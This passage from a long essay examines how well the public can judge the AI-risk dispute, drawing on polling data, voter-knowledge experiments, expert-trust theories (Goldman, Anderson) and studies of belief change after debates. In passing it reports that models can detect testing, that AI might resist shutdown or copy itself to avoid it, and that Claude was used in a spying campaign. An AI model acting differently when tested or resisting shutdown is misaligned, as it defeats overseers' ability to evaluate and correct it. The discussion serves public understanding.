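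In a crude version of Converse's theory, each person either has a fixed opinion or answers at random every time. If the two groups give the same overall mix of answers, the correlation equals the share of people with a fixed opinion. A correlation of 0.64 would then mean that more than a third of the public answered at random. This is probably too pessimistic, because people also change their minds and make slips. When the same people reported how often they had used AI in the past month, which they ought to know, the correlation was only 0.66. Opinions about AI in general therefore seem almost as stable as people's reports of their own behaviour. The comparison slightly overstates the stability of opinions, since the 0.64 is based on only 1,089 people, apparently because it leaves out anyone who answered "not sure".

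Some of the instability was clearly real change in opinion. Answers about building data centres nearby had a correlation of 0.55, but opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, a shift that random answering would not explain.

Random answers distort some polls more than others. Respondents to the ABC poll said by 57% to 42% that AI was bad for society. If a third of them had picked one of the two answers at random, the people with real opinions would have split by about 60% to 38%, so the random answers would have made the majority look slightly smaller than it was.

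The extinction figure is less reliable. If the question offered three levels of risk, people choosing at random would pick "high" a third of the time, the same share as in the poll. Chance is not the whole explanation, since 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. But a legislator should probably give more weight to the demand for regulation. In the summer Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Random answers would be split evenly among the three options, so with only 8% saying "too much", at most about a quarter of respondents can have answered at random.

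People can also give unstable answers because they have mixed feelings. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. They found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. Someone with both feelings may sincerely favour a slowdown after reading about a cyberattack and just as sincerely oppose it after reading about a new medicine.

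None of the repeated questions was about whether training removes unintended goals or whether tests can be trusted. Non-attitudes are probably much more common on those subjects, because fewer people will have thought about them before a pollster asks.

### Paying people for correct answers

Low scores on a knowledge survey may also reflect a lack of effort, since the questions come as a surprise and careless answers have no consequences. In *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, Prior and Lupia (2008) tested how much this matters in an online survey of 1,220 Americans in the two weeks before the 2004 presidential election. They asked 14 factual questions, mostly about campaign issues, such as the unemployment rate and the candidates' positions on tax cuts.

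Prior and Lupia divided the respondents at random into four groups. Half had one minute for each question, and the other half had 24 hours for the whole set, so they could look things up. Within each half, some earned $1 for every correct answer and the rest earned nothing. The table gives the average number of correct answers, by how closely people said they followed politics.

| Follows politics | One minute, unpaid | One minute, paid | 24 hours, unpaid | 24 hours, paid |
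|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the time | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Some of the time | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Now and then, or hardly at all | 3.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Everyone | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Nobody could learn much in a minute, so the gain from 4.5 to 5.0 must have come mainly from people trying harder to remember. Almost all of the gain came from people with a moderate interest in politics. Money alone didn't improve the results of the least interested, presumably because they had little to remember, but they did better when they had a day to look for answers.

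These results only partly fit the theory of rational ignorance. People who had a day but no pay looked up answers anyway. Downs allowed for people who enjoy being informed, and the respondents knew they would see their score at the end, so pride may have motivated them too. Adding pay to the extra time raised the average by only 0.2, which could easily be chance. Even with a day and a dollar for each answer, people got more than eight of the 14 questions wrong. That is less surprising if their time was worth $20 an hour, as in the earlier example, because a dollar would then pay for only three minutes of searching.

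The Rutgers score may therefore understate how well Americans could answer if they had a reason to try. If pay and time raised that score by the same proportion, the average would go from 48% to about 60%. But the experiment is a poor guide to whether payment would help people judge the AI safety dispute. People can look up the unemployment rate in an almanac, but no reference book can settle whether training removes unintended goals. Someone who is good at finding facts may still struggle to weigh two experts' arguments.

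### Making people vote

Governments have used both pay and compulsion to get citizens to take part in politics. *The Paradox of Compulsory Voting* (Milner, Loewen and Hicks, 2007) describes how officials in ancient Athens used a rope soaked in red dye to drive people from the marketplace to the assembly. The city later paid poor citizens to attend. More than 20 democracies have since made voting compulsory, and their turnout in national elections is about 15 percentage points higher on average.

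Some supporters of compulsory voting expect it to make people better informed. The theory of rational ignorance gives little reason to expect this, because a compulsory vote is no more likely to decide an election than a voluntary one. If compulsion does lead people to learn, it is probably for another reason, such as embarrassment at voting without knowing much about the choices.

In *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?* (2008), Loewen, Milner and Hicks tested this question during the Quebec provincial election of March 2007. They studied 121 students, all eligible to vote for the first time (Loewen, *Compulsory Voting and Voter Knowledge*, 2008). About half were promised $25 for taking two tests on civic affairs, while the rest had to take the tests and also vote to get the same $25 (*The Clueless Voter*, Wilson Quarterly).

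Milner and colleagues concluded that making young people vote does not necessarily increase their knowledge of politics or their attention to it. Students who had to vote did not discuss politics more often, and there was only slight evidence that they followed the news more closely, as The Wilson Quarterly reports. But with about 60 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more (a measure of how much people's scores vary), so they could easily have missed a smaller gain.

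Shineman (2016), in *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed*, reached the opposite conclusion. She recruited about 180 adults before San Francisco's November 2011 city election and paid them $25 to complete two surveys. She also gave half of them help registering and voting, and a $25 prepaid card that she would cancel if official records showed they had not voted. Neither payment depended on learning about the candidates.

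After the election, the people she had mobilised scored about 8 points higher out of 100 both at matching candidates for mayor to their parties and at placing candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. They were also about 12 percentage points more likely to name someone the Democratic Party had endorsed for mayor. They were no more interested in politics outside the campaign.

Her evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The mobilised group also knew more about the city's voting system, but she had given them a handout that explained it. Several of the other gains are statistically significant at the usual level only if we assume that mobilisation could not have made people less informed. The gain in matching candidates to parties is the most convincing, because it remains clear when she compares each person's answers before and after the election.

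The two experiments' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Judging by the margins of error, the San Francisco gains were at most about a third of a standard deviation, which the Quebec experiment was too small to detect reliably. The elections also differed. In Quebec, three parties were competing, so students could choose by party without learning anything more. San Francisco's contests were non-partisan and had 25 candidates in total, and few voters can have known much about most of them. A party label is a cue, an easily obtained signal that people use instead of studying an issue. An obligation to vote may lead people to learn more where no such cue is available.

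Paying a few dozen students $25 gives parties no reason to change their campaigns, but if the law required everyone to vote, parties might try to inform people they now ignore. Studies of actual laws offer limited support for this. Miles and Mullinix (2021), in *(Un)Informed Voting?*, note that comparisons between and within countries have reached mixed conclusions about whether compulsory voting increases political knowledge. A research review by the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government finds little evidence that it makes people more informed or engaged. The review also finds that compulsion increases invalid ballots, so some people evidently turn up without choosing anyone.

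Even if Shineman is right, the voters she studied learned mostly about the candidates and who supported them. In an election where AI was a major issue, people obliged to vote would probably learn which candidates wanted a pause, and who had endorsed them, well before they learned anything about how developers train a model.

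## Judging the experts instead of the arguments

A voter who knows nothing about how developers train AI systems could still vote sensibly on a pause if she knew whom to believe. Relying on a cue such as an endorsement takes far less time than study. In the earlier worked example, an unselfish voter's 40 hours of study cost $800 and returned about $283. If she spent one hour checking which experts to trust, and this improved her choice by one percentage point rather than ten, the hour would cost $20 and return about $28. That hour would still not be worth it for a selfish voter, but she might hear an endorsement on the car radio without trying.

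### Voting by endorsement

The best-known evidence that cues work comes from California, where voters in 1988 faced five complicated ballot proposals on car insurance. Neither main party had backed any of them, so voters could not rely on party loyalty. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, some of it through groups that looked like consumer organisations.

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters on whether they knew what each proposal would do, such as limit lawyers' fees, and which side the industry was on. He found that badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed ones. The table shows by how many percentage points each group's vote differed from that of people who knew both the proposals' contents and the industry's position.

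| Proposition | Knew only the industry's position | Knew only the contents | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| 106 | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

Lupia marked generously, counting many blank answers as correct, so someone guessing sensibly had a better than even chance of being classed as well informed. If blanks earn nothing and wrong answers lose marks, the gap for people who knew only the industry's position grows to between 3 and 8 points, still much smaller than the gap of 11 to 36 points for people who knew neither.

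The comparison also favours the cue, because everyone in the best-informed group knew the industry's position too. If knowing that position pushed people towards the same vote, both groups would have voted alike whether or not that vote served their interests.

Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, asked people what they wanted as well as how they voted. Their students interviewed 1,002 voters in San Diego in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made utilities generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. People who knew that the utilities opposed it voted much like people who knew basic facts about it, as Lupia would predict. But most people voted in line with their stated preferences whatever they knew, and neither group did so more often than uninformed voters. The people whose votes didn't match their preferences were mostly supporters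 of renewable energy who voted no, perhaps because rejecting a complicated proposal felt safer, though some may have thought this one badly designed.

If voters do treat "no" as the safe answer, the wording of a ballot question on AI could matter more than any endorsement. A proposal to pause development and a proposal to end an existing pause would both lose some votes for this reason.

### When a cue deserves trust

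In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia and McCubbins worked out when a listener should believe someone who might be lying. In Lupia's (2004) summary of the model, a speaker tells a voter which of two options is better, but the voter is unsure what he knows and what he wants. Without outside pressure, he can persuade her only if she thinks he is knowledgeable and shares her interests. Three things can make up for a lack of trust: a chance that somebody will check what he says, a penalty for lying, or a visible effort he would make only if he cared about the result. Jurors can believe strangers for similar reasons, since lawyers cross-examine witnesses and a witness who lies can go to prison.

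A speaker whose interests oppose the voter's can also be useful, as long as the voter knows what those interests are. If insurers support a proposal, a driver who wants cheaper insurance can infer that she should probably vote against it. Hidden interests are more of a problem, which is presumably why the industry gave money to groups with friendlier names.

Endorsements in the AI dispute meet these conditions unevenly. The people who know most about the newest systems generally work for the companies that sell them. Penalties for lying work better for claims about past events than for forecasts. Company representatives who testified under oath in New York could face prosecution for lying about a past incident. But Kokotajlo's forecast to the Senate about automated AI research was an opinion, and proving that he didn't hold it would be nearly impossible. A citizens' assembly could give other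 voters a cue from people with less financial interest in the dispute, though its members would know less than the insiders.

### What a novice can check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another when they contradict each other. By "novice" he means someone who cannot use her own opinion of the subject to settle the matter. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

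A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can notice how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise, although Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is. Suppose a sceptic says that machines have no survival instinct, and a safety researcher replies that a system might resist being switched off just to finish its task. A listener who doesn't know which of them is right can still tell whether the sceptic answers this objection, for example by saying that developers could train systems to accept being switched off, or only repeats that machines have no instincts.

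Experts on the two sides have very similar credentials. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks this is nonsense.

Goldman shows that when novices count the experts on each side, a large majority can provide no more evidence than a single expert. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn that AI is dangerous when it is as when it isn't. A novice who started at 50% should move to 67% after hearing one such warning. Nine more warnings from equally reliable experts who judged independently should take her above 99.9%. But if the other nine repeat whatever the first one says, they would repeat the warning whether or not AI is dangerous, so she should stay at 67%.

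In general, if expert X asserts a claim H, the agreement of a second expert, Y, is further evidence for H only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

Y can fail this test without following X blindly. If he sides with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, his agreement gives the novice no new evidence. His agreement counts if he had some chance of catching X's mistake, perhaps because he ran his own experiments or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning.

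AI researchers' opinions are probably only partly independent. Many safety researchers have read the same few authors and come through the same few training programmes, so a sceptic can fairly discount some of their agreement. The same goes for machine-learning researchers who dismiss the danger, since most of those in Field's survey barely knew one of the main arguments for it, and some may have picked up their colleagues' view. A poll's result also depends on who counts as an expert. A poll of machine-learning authors includes few people who study AI safety, whereas a poll of safety researchers consists largely of people who joined the field because they were worried.

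Novices can often learn about experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI, however, people can benefit from either playing down the danger or emphasising it. Companies want customers to think their products are safe, but they also gain from a reputation for building something immensely powerful. Many safety researchers depend on donors who take the danger seriously. LeCun spent years at Meta and then founded a company that is trying a different approach to AI, so he benefits if people think current systems are a dead end.

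Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Predicting an eclipse takes an astronomer, but anyone can see whether it happens. Some forecasts about AI can already be checked this way. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2022 LeCun said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Hinton expected too much of AI and LeCun too little, so a leading figure on each side has made a confident mistake.

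Neither forecast was about losing control of AI, and track records are of little use on that question so far. Nearly everyone who warns of a catastrophe expects it from systems that do not exist yet. They would therefore have predicted the same uneventful years as an expert who has correctly denied every year that AI will cause a catastrophe.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later response to Goldman, argues that judging the experts does not reliably give a novice a better-justified view. This seems right about the overall size of the danger from AI. It is less convincing about narrower claims, such as how soon a model will pass a particular test, because those forecasts can be checked within months and anyone can count how often each expert was right.

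### Waiting for a consensus

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can usually work out which scientists to trust. A citizen should check three things:

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people from those with no scientific training, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders. The weight of their testimony rises steeply near the top.
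- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest, faked or cherry-picked data, and misrepresenting opponents all count against a person.
- **Responsibility.** Scientists should answer to their peers. Avoiding peer review counts against them, as does repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it without answering the refutation.

The citizen should then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, using surveys of experts, literature reviews and statements from leading scientific bodies. If they do, she should accept their view even if a few dissent. If they do not, Anderson advises her to suspend judgement.

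Anderson's criteria work well for her own example, climate change. In one survey she cites, 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to global warming. The criteria work less well for AI because they rule out too many people. Almost everyone with direct knowledge of the newest models has a conflict of interest. Companies announce results on their own websites, and safety researchers often post their work online without peer review, so both sides would score lower on responsibility. It is also unclear which field to rank people in. LeCun ranks at the top in machine learning, but much of the work on unintended goals comes from people who would rank lower in that field.

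A citizen can still follow Anderson's advice one question at a time. The International AI Safety Report is close to the kind of consensus statement she recommends, and it says that some models can now detect when someone is testing them. A citizen can accept this finding while suspending judgement on whether AI will escape human control.

But if she suspends judgement, she still has to decide how to vote. If Congress waits for the experts to agree, it is choosing to let the companies carry on in the meantime. Someone who has no idea whether the danger is closer to 1% or 20% may still think that both figures justify strict rules, or that neither does. How much risk to accept is a question of values, and Anderson says scientists have no special expertise on such questions.

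### The insiders' warnings of 2026

In 2026 many of the warnings came from people inside the industry. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk supported the call. Employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Researchers who had resigned from AI companies, including Kokotajlo, gave evidence to politicians.

These warnings appear to be admissions against the speaker's own interests. A company head who says that his industry may lose control of its product invites regulation and lawsuits, and may frighten off customers. Drug companies do not usually ask for their own trials to go more slowly, so when an AI company makes a similar request, a listener might conclude that it must be seriously worried.

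Warnings from AI company leaders could also be self-serving. A rich company can comply with strict rules more easily than a small rival can, and a slower race would let the leading companies save money while keeping their lead. Warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. Musk signed a public letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and launched xAI the same year.

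Both interpretations had prominent supporters before the September announcements. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude for much of a spying campaign, with little human help. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy took this as proof that regulating AI had to become a national priority immediately. LeCun told him he was "being played" by people who wanted to regulate freely available models out of existence. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, had made a similar accusation against Anthropic a month earlier. But LeCun worked for Meta, which had released such models, and Sacks served a president who favoured light regulation, so citizens would have reason to consider their interests too.

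In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a speaker's words are better evidence when he has to give something up to say them. Delaying a flagship model while rivals continue, as Anthropic said it had done in November, is a much larger sacrifice than saying that everyone should slow down. It is also harder to explain as an attempt to hold others back, although the company also asked for a law that would bind them. Outsiders cannot check the announcement, but Anthropic's recent stock-market listing may make it more believable, because a listed company can be sued for misleading its investors.

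Resigning can cost an individual even more. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares, and he kept them. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecasts are accurate. People who resign over safety are also self-selected. If ten researchers leave a company in alarm and a thousand stay, the thousand may think the danger is exaggerated, or they may be frightened too but stay because they are well paid.

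Goldman's question about independence applies to the employees' letter. Colleagues who read and discuss the same internal reports provide less evidence than the same number of strangers would. Altman's and Musk's agreement with Amodei is also weaker evidence than two separate warnings would be, because it came within hours of his statement. It is still some evidence, since each has seen his own company's systems.

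Anderson's account of the Oregon Petition, a list of people who rejected the scientific view of global warming, shows why it is also worth checking the signers' expertise in any letter with many signatures. Of the petition's 31,072 claimed signers, only 3,697 said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed doctorates in climate science. Only one was an active researcher, and six said they would no longer sign. AI company employees who sign a letter are easier to identify, but a citizen would still want to know how many of them work on the systems in question.

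### How people decide whom to believe

People's values affect whom they regard as an expert. Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and impressive credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author was quoted as saying that global warming posed a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communal values agreed that the author was a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When the same authors called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed. So people may apply Anderson's criteria carefully to experts they dislike and hardly at all to those they agree with.

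Open disagreement among experts makes it easier to judge the experts instead of their arguments. *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (Dieckmann et al., 2017) studied how lay people explain such disputes. They may think that an expert is incompetent or biased, or that the world is so complex and random that even good experts disagree. The explanations people preferred varied with their education and their skill with numbers.

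A voter who thinks AI experts disagree because they are all biased has little reason to listen to any of them, and may fall back on her party's position. If she thinks they disagree because nobody can yet predict how much more capable systems will behave, she can learn from the disagreement that no one can rule out a bad outcome. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the experts' differing interests are much easier to see on television than the difficulty of the subject.

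### Whether knowledge brings people together

Better-informed citizens can disagree more than less-informed ones. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Kahan and colleagues studied a sample of 1,540 American adults. Among people with egalitarian and communal values, those who knew more science and were better with numbers worried more about climate change. Among people with hierarchical and individualist values, those who did better on both measures worried less, so the gap between the two groups was widest among the best informed.

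Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) looked for the same pattern across six subjects in a large national survey. Americans with more education or scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over stem-cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, but not over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Knowledge therefore seems to go with wider divisions mainly on subjects already tied to a political or religious identity.

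Kahan attributes this to motivated reasoning, since people who are good at reasoning are also good at defending their side. He and his colleagues tested this by giving people a table of numbers to interpret. For some, the numbers described a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. More numerate people were usually better at reading the skin-cream table, but with the handgun table their skill helped mostly when the right answer suited their politics.

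Later evidence for this has been weak. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the test on a large random sample of Americans and found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The survey pattern also looks weaker outside the United States. Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2021) analysed data from 64 countries and found that more educated people were generally more likely to accept climate change. This effect was smaller on the political right in richer countries, but it did not reverse.

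A simpler explanation for the American surveys is that educated people follow politics more closely, so they are more likely to know their party's view and adopt it. If so, they are using a cue, much as Lupia's voters did, and teaching them more science would neither cause the gap nor close it.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

The Rutgers surveys show the clearest sign of partisanship over AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. The samples were not random, but in random samples of this size, chance could explain a change of only about three or four points in each party.

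The change of president between the two surveys is a more likely cause than anything people learned about the technology, since new information would be unlikely to reassure Republicans and alarm Democrats by about the same amount. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and sided with the industry on regulation, so Republicans may have been expressing confidence in the government and Democrats distrust of it. If so, voters were taking cues about AI from people who know little about how it works.

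Opinion on policy has not divided in the same way. In the 2026 survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. This makes AI look more like genetically modified food than climate change, at least for now, but the parties once held similar views on climate change too. Anderson reports that in 1998 just under half of each party believed global warming was happening, and that by 2008 the figures were 76% for Democrats and 41% for Republicans.

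The industries threatened by climate policy paid for much of the campaign against the science, whereas some AI companies are asking for regulation, which may slow any similar split over AI. But Republican leaders have argued against hasty regulation while most Republican voters want strict rules, so voters who follow their leaders could change their minds. An early warning sign would be a wider party gap on regulation among people who know more about AI than among those who know less. Researchers could look for this in the Rutgers data, which include both party and scores on the 12 statements about AI.

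## What happens when people hear the AI risk arguments

Surveys like Rutgers' compare people who already know different amounts about AI, so they can't show how learning changes people's views. To find that out, researchers have to present the arguments to people and record their opinions before and after. Studies that do this for AI risk suggest that newcomers change their opinions fairly easily and specialists hardly at all. It is much less clear whether the newcomers understand the dispute any better afterwards.

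### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spent 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from AI safety researchers. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human goals better. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

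Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The table groups respondents by how much they said they had already heard about the subject and omits one person who had heard nothing.

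| Heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

After an hour of listening, people were also more confident in their estimates. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Average confidence on a five-point scale rose by 0.3 overall and by 0.8 in the least experienced group, who had heard only a little before.

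These people were far from typical. Even before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. The two men on stage also wrote the study, which had no control group, so the rise could partly reflect politeness towards the speaker. Only about half the audience completed both surveys, and people who left early may have been the least impressed. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance. The average change is also imprecise because the survey offered only seven bands, so someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

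The difference between newcomers and experts may be exaggerated because people reported their previous familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard a striking argument for the first time might have rated her earlier knowledge lower than she would have beforehand.

Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the risk were not noticeably more worried than people who had heard a little. If hearing the arguments permanently raised everyone's estimate by 12 points, the first group should have started higher. Perhaps they had also read the replies, or had been alarmed once and calmed down. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk with that title may also be unusually worried already. A second survey a few months later would have helped to separate these explanations.

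### Persuasion without understanding

Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates moved also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and had gained clarity. But people can become more confident for bad reasons. The survey answers would be the same whether a listener raised her estimate because she followed the reasoning about unintended goals or because Soares seemed sincere or the people in the next row looked frightened.

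A test of understanding could cover the arguments as well as the settled facts a pollster might ask about, since experts can agree on what the arguments are. The organisers could have asked listeners to explain why a system might resist being switched off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, and then to apply the idea to an example Soares had not used. They could also have asked for the best objection to his case and for a finding that would make the danger seem less likely. A test can also check whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, since someone who says she is 80% sure of each answer should get about 80% of them right. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of people who discuss politics with chatbots, treats changes in knowledge and confidence as separate outcomes, and organisers of some deliberative polls also test knowledge directly.

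An experiment could also test whether the quality of the argument matters by giving half the audience the normal talk and the other half a version with a serious mistake in the reasoning. If both halves changed their views by the same amount, they were probably responding to something other than the reasoning. Researchers could also have a worried expert and a sceptic speak in different orders to different audiences. People who weigh what they hear should end up with roughly the same views whoever speaks first.

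### Debates between experts

An audience that hears both sides may become less convinced of the risk. On 22 June 2023, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a net swing of three percentage points to the sceptics, which won them the debate, although a large majority of the audience still agreed with the motion.

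A three-point swing is probably too small to mean much. According to comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the voting system failed at the end and people had to vote by email. If 300 people voted, for example, the margin of error would be about five points, not counting any difference between those who voted and those who didn't.

The three-point swing to the sceptics is a net figure, so it also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The swing would have been the same if 15% of the audience had moved to the sceptics and 12% had moved away from them. It therefore doesn't establish that only 3% of the audience changed their minds, as Munk Debates (2023) said when summarising a news report.

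In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). All of the worried participants were specialists, as were two of the sceptics. The other nine sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

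At the start of the exercise, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the worried group's had fallen to 20%, but many participants did not think the arguments had changed their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the exercise in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

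Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed about progress in AI, and both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They differed on what would follow, and when. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being, the median probability was 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics.

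These forecasts rested on different views about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants gave more weight to such arguments and to the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their forecasts. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap by only about 5%. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, so the Hugging Face attack may have done more to change such people's minds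 than another eight weeks of discussion would have.

Opponents can also continue to disagree after working together on subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had done joint research with their critics reported whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

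The institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, so an undecided citizen might learn more than they did. But 0.12% and 20% can't both be good estimates of the risk, so at least one group of capable people studied the dispute for weeks, understood the other side, and still ended up far from the truth. A citizen who listens to the arguments for an evening is very unlikely to work out which group that was.

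A person who has never heard of instrumental convergence can learn in an hour that the idea exists and roughly how it works, which removes some of the radical ignorance Friedman describes. She can also learn which claims experts dispute and which they accept. If she comes away with a much higher estimate of the danger, she should suspect that a sceptical speaker could have lowered it just as easily.

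### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

Mitchell also objected at the Munk Debate that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now.

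Some participants read five headlines and short story introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Headlines contain very little reasoning, so this is further evidence that people's opinions about the danger can change without their understanding it any better.

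Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

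The experiments show that a person can worry about both dangers at once, but this doesn't mean a government can deal with both. Rating scales let people be concerned about everything, while officials' time and research money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the worry that discussing extinction draws attention away from immediate harms, since attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside that discussion. This is reassuring, though attention to them might have grown faster if nobody had discussed extinction.

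### Learning from a chatbot

Anyone with an internet connection can question a chatbot about Soares's or LeCun's arguments, though few citizens can question either man in person. The chatbot can explain unfamiliar terms, answer follow-up questions and argue the other side on request. This could change the calculation for the unselfish voter in the earlier worked example. If a chatbot could teach her in 14 hours what would otherwise take 40, the benefit of studying would be just enough to justify the time.

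The evidence that chatbots teach people about politics is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they save time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which Luettgau and colleagues concluded that conversations with AI increase political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet on one's own. This seems to hold at least for political facts that researchers can test.

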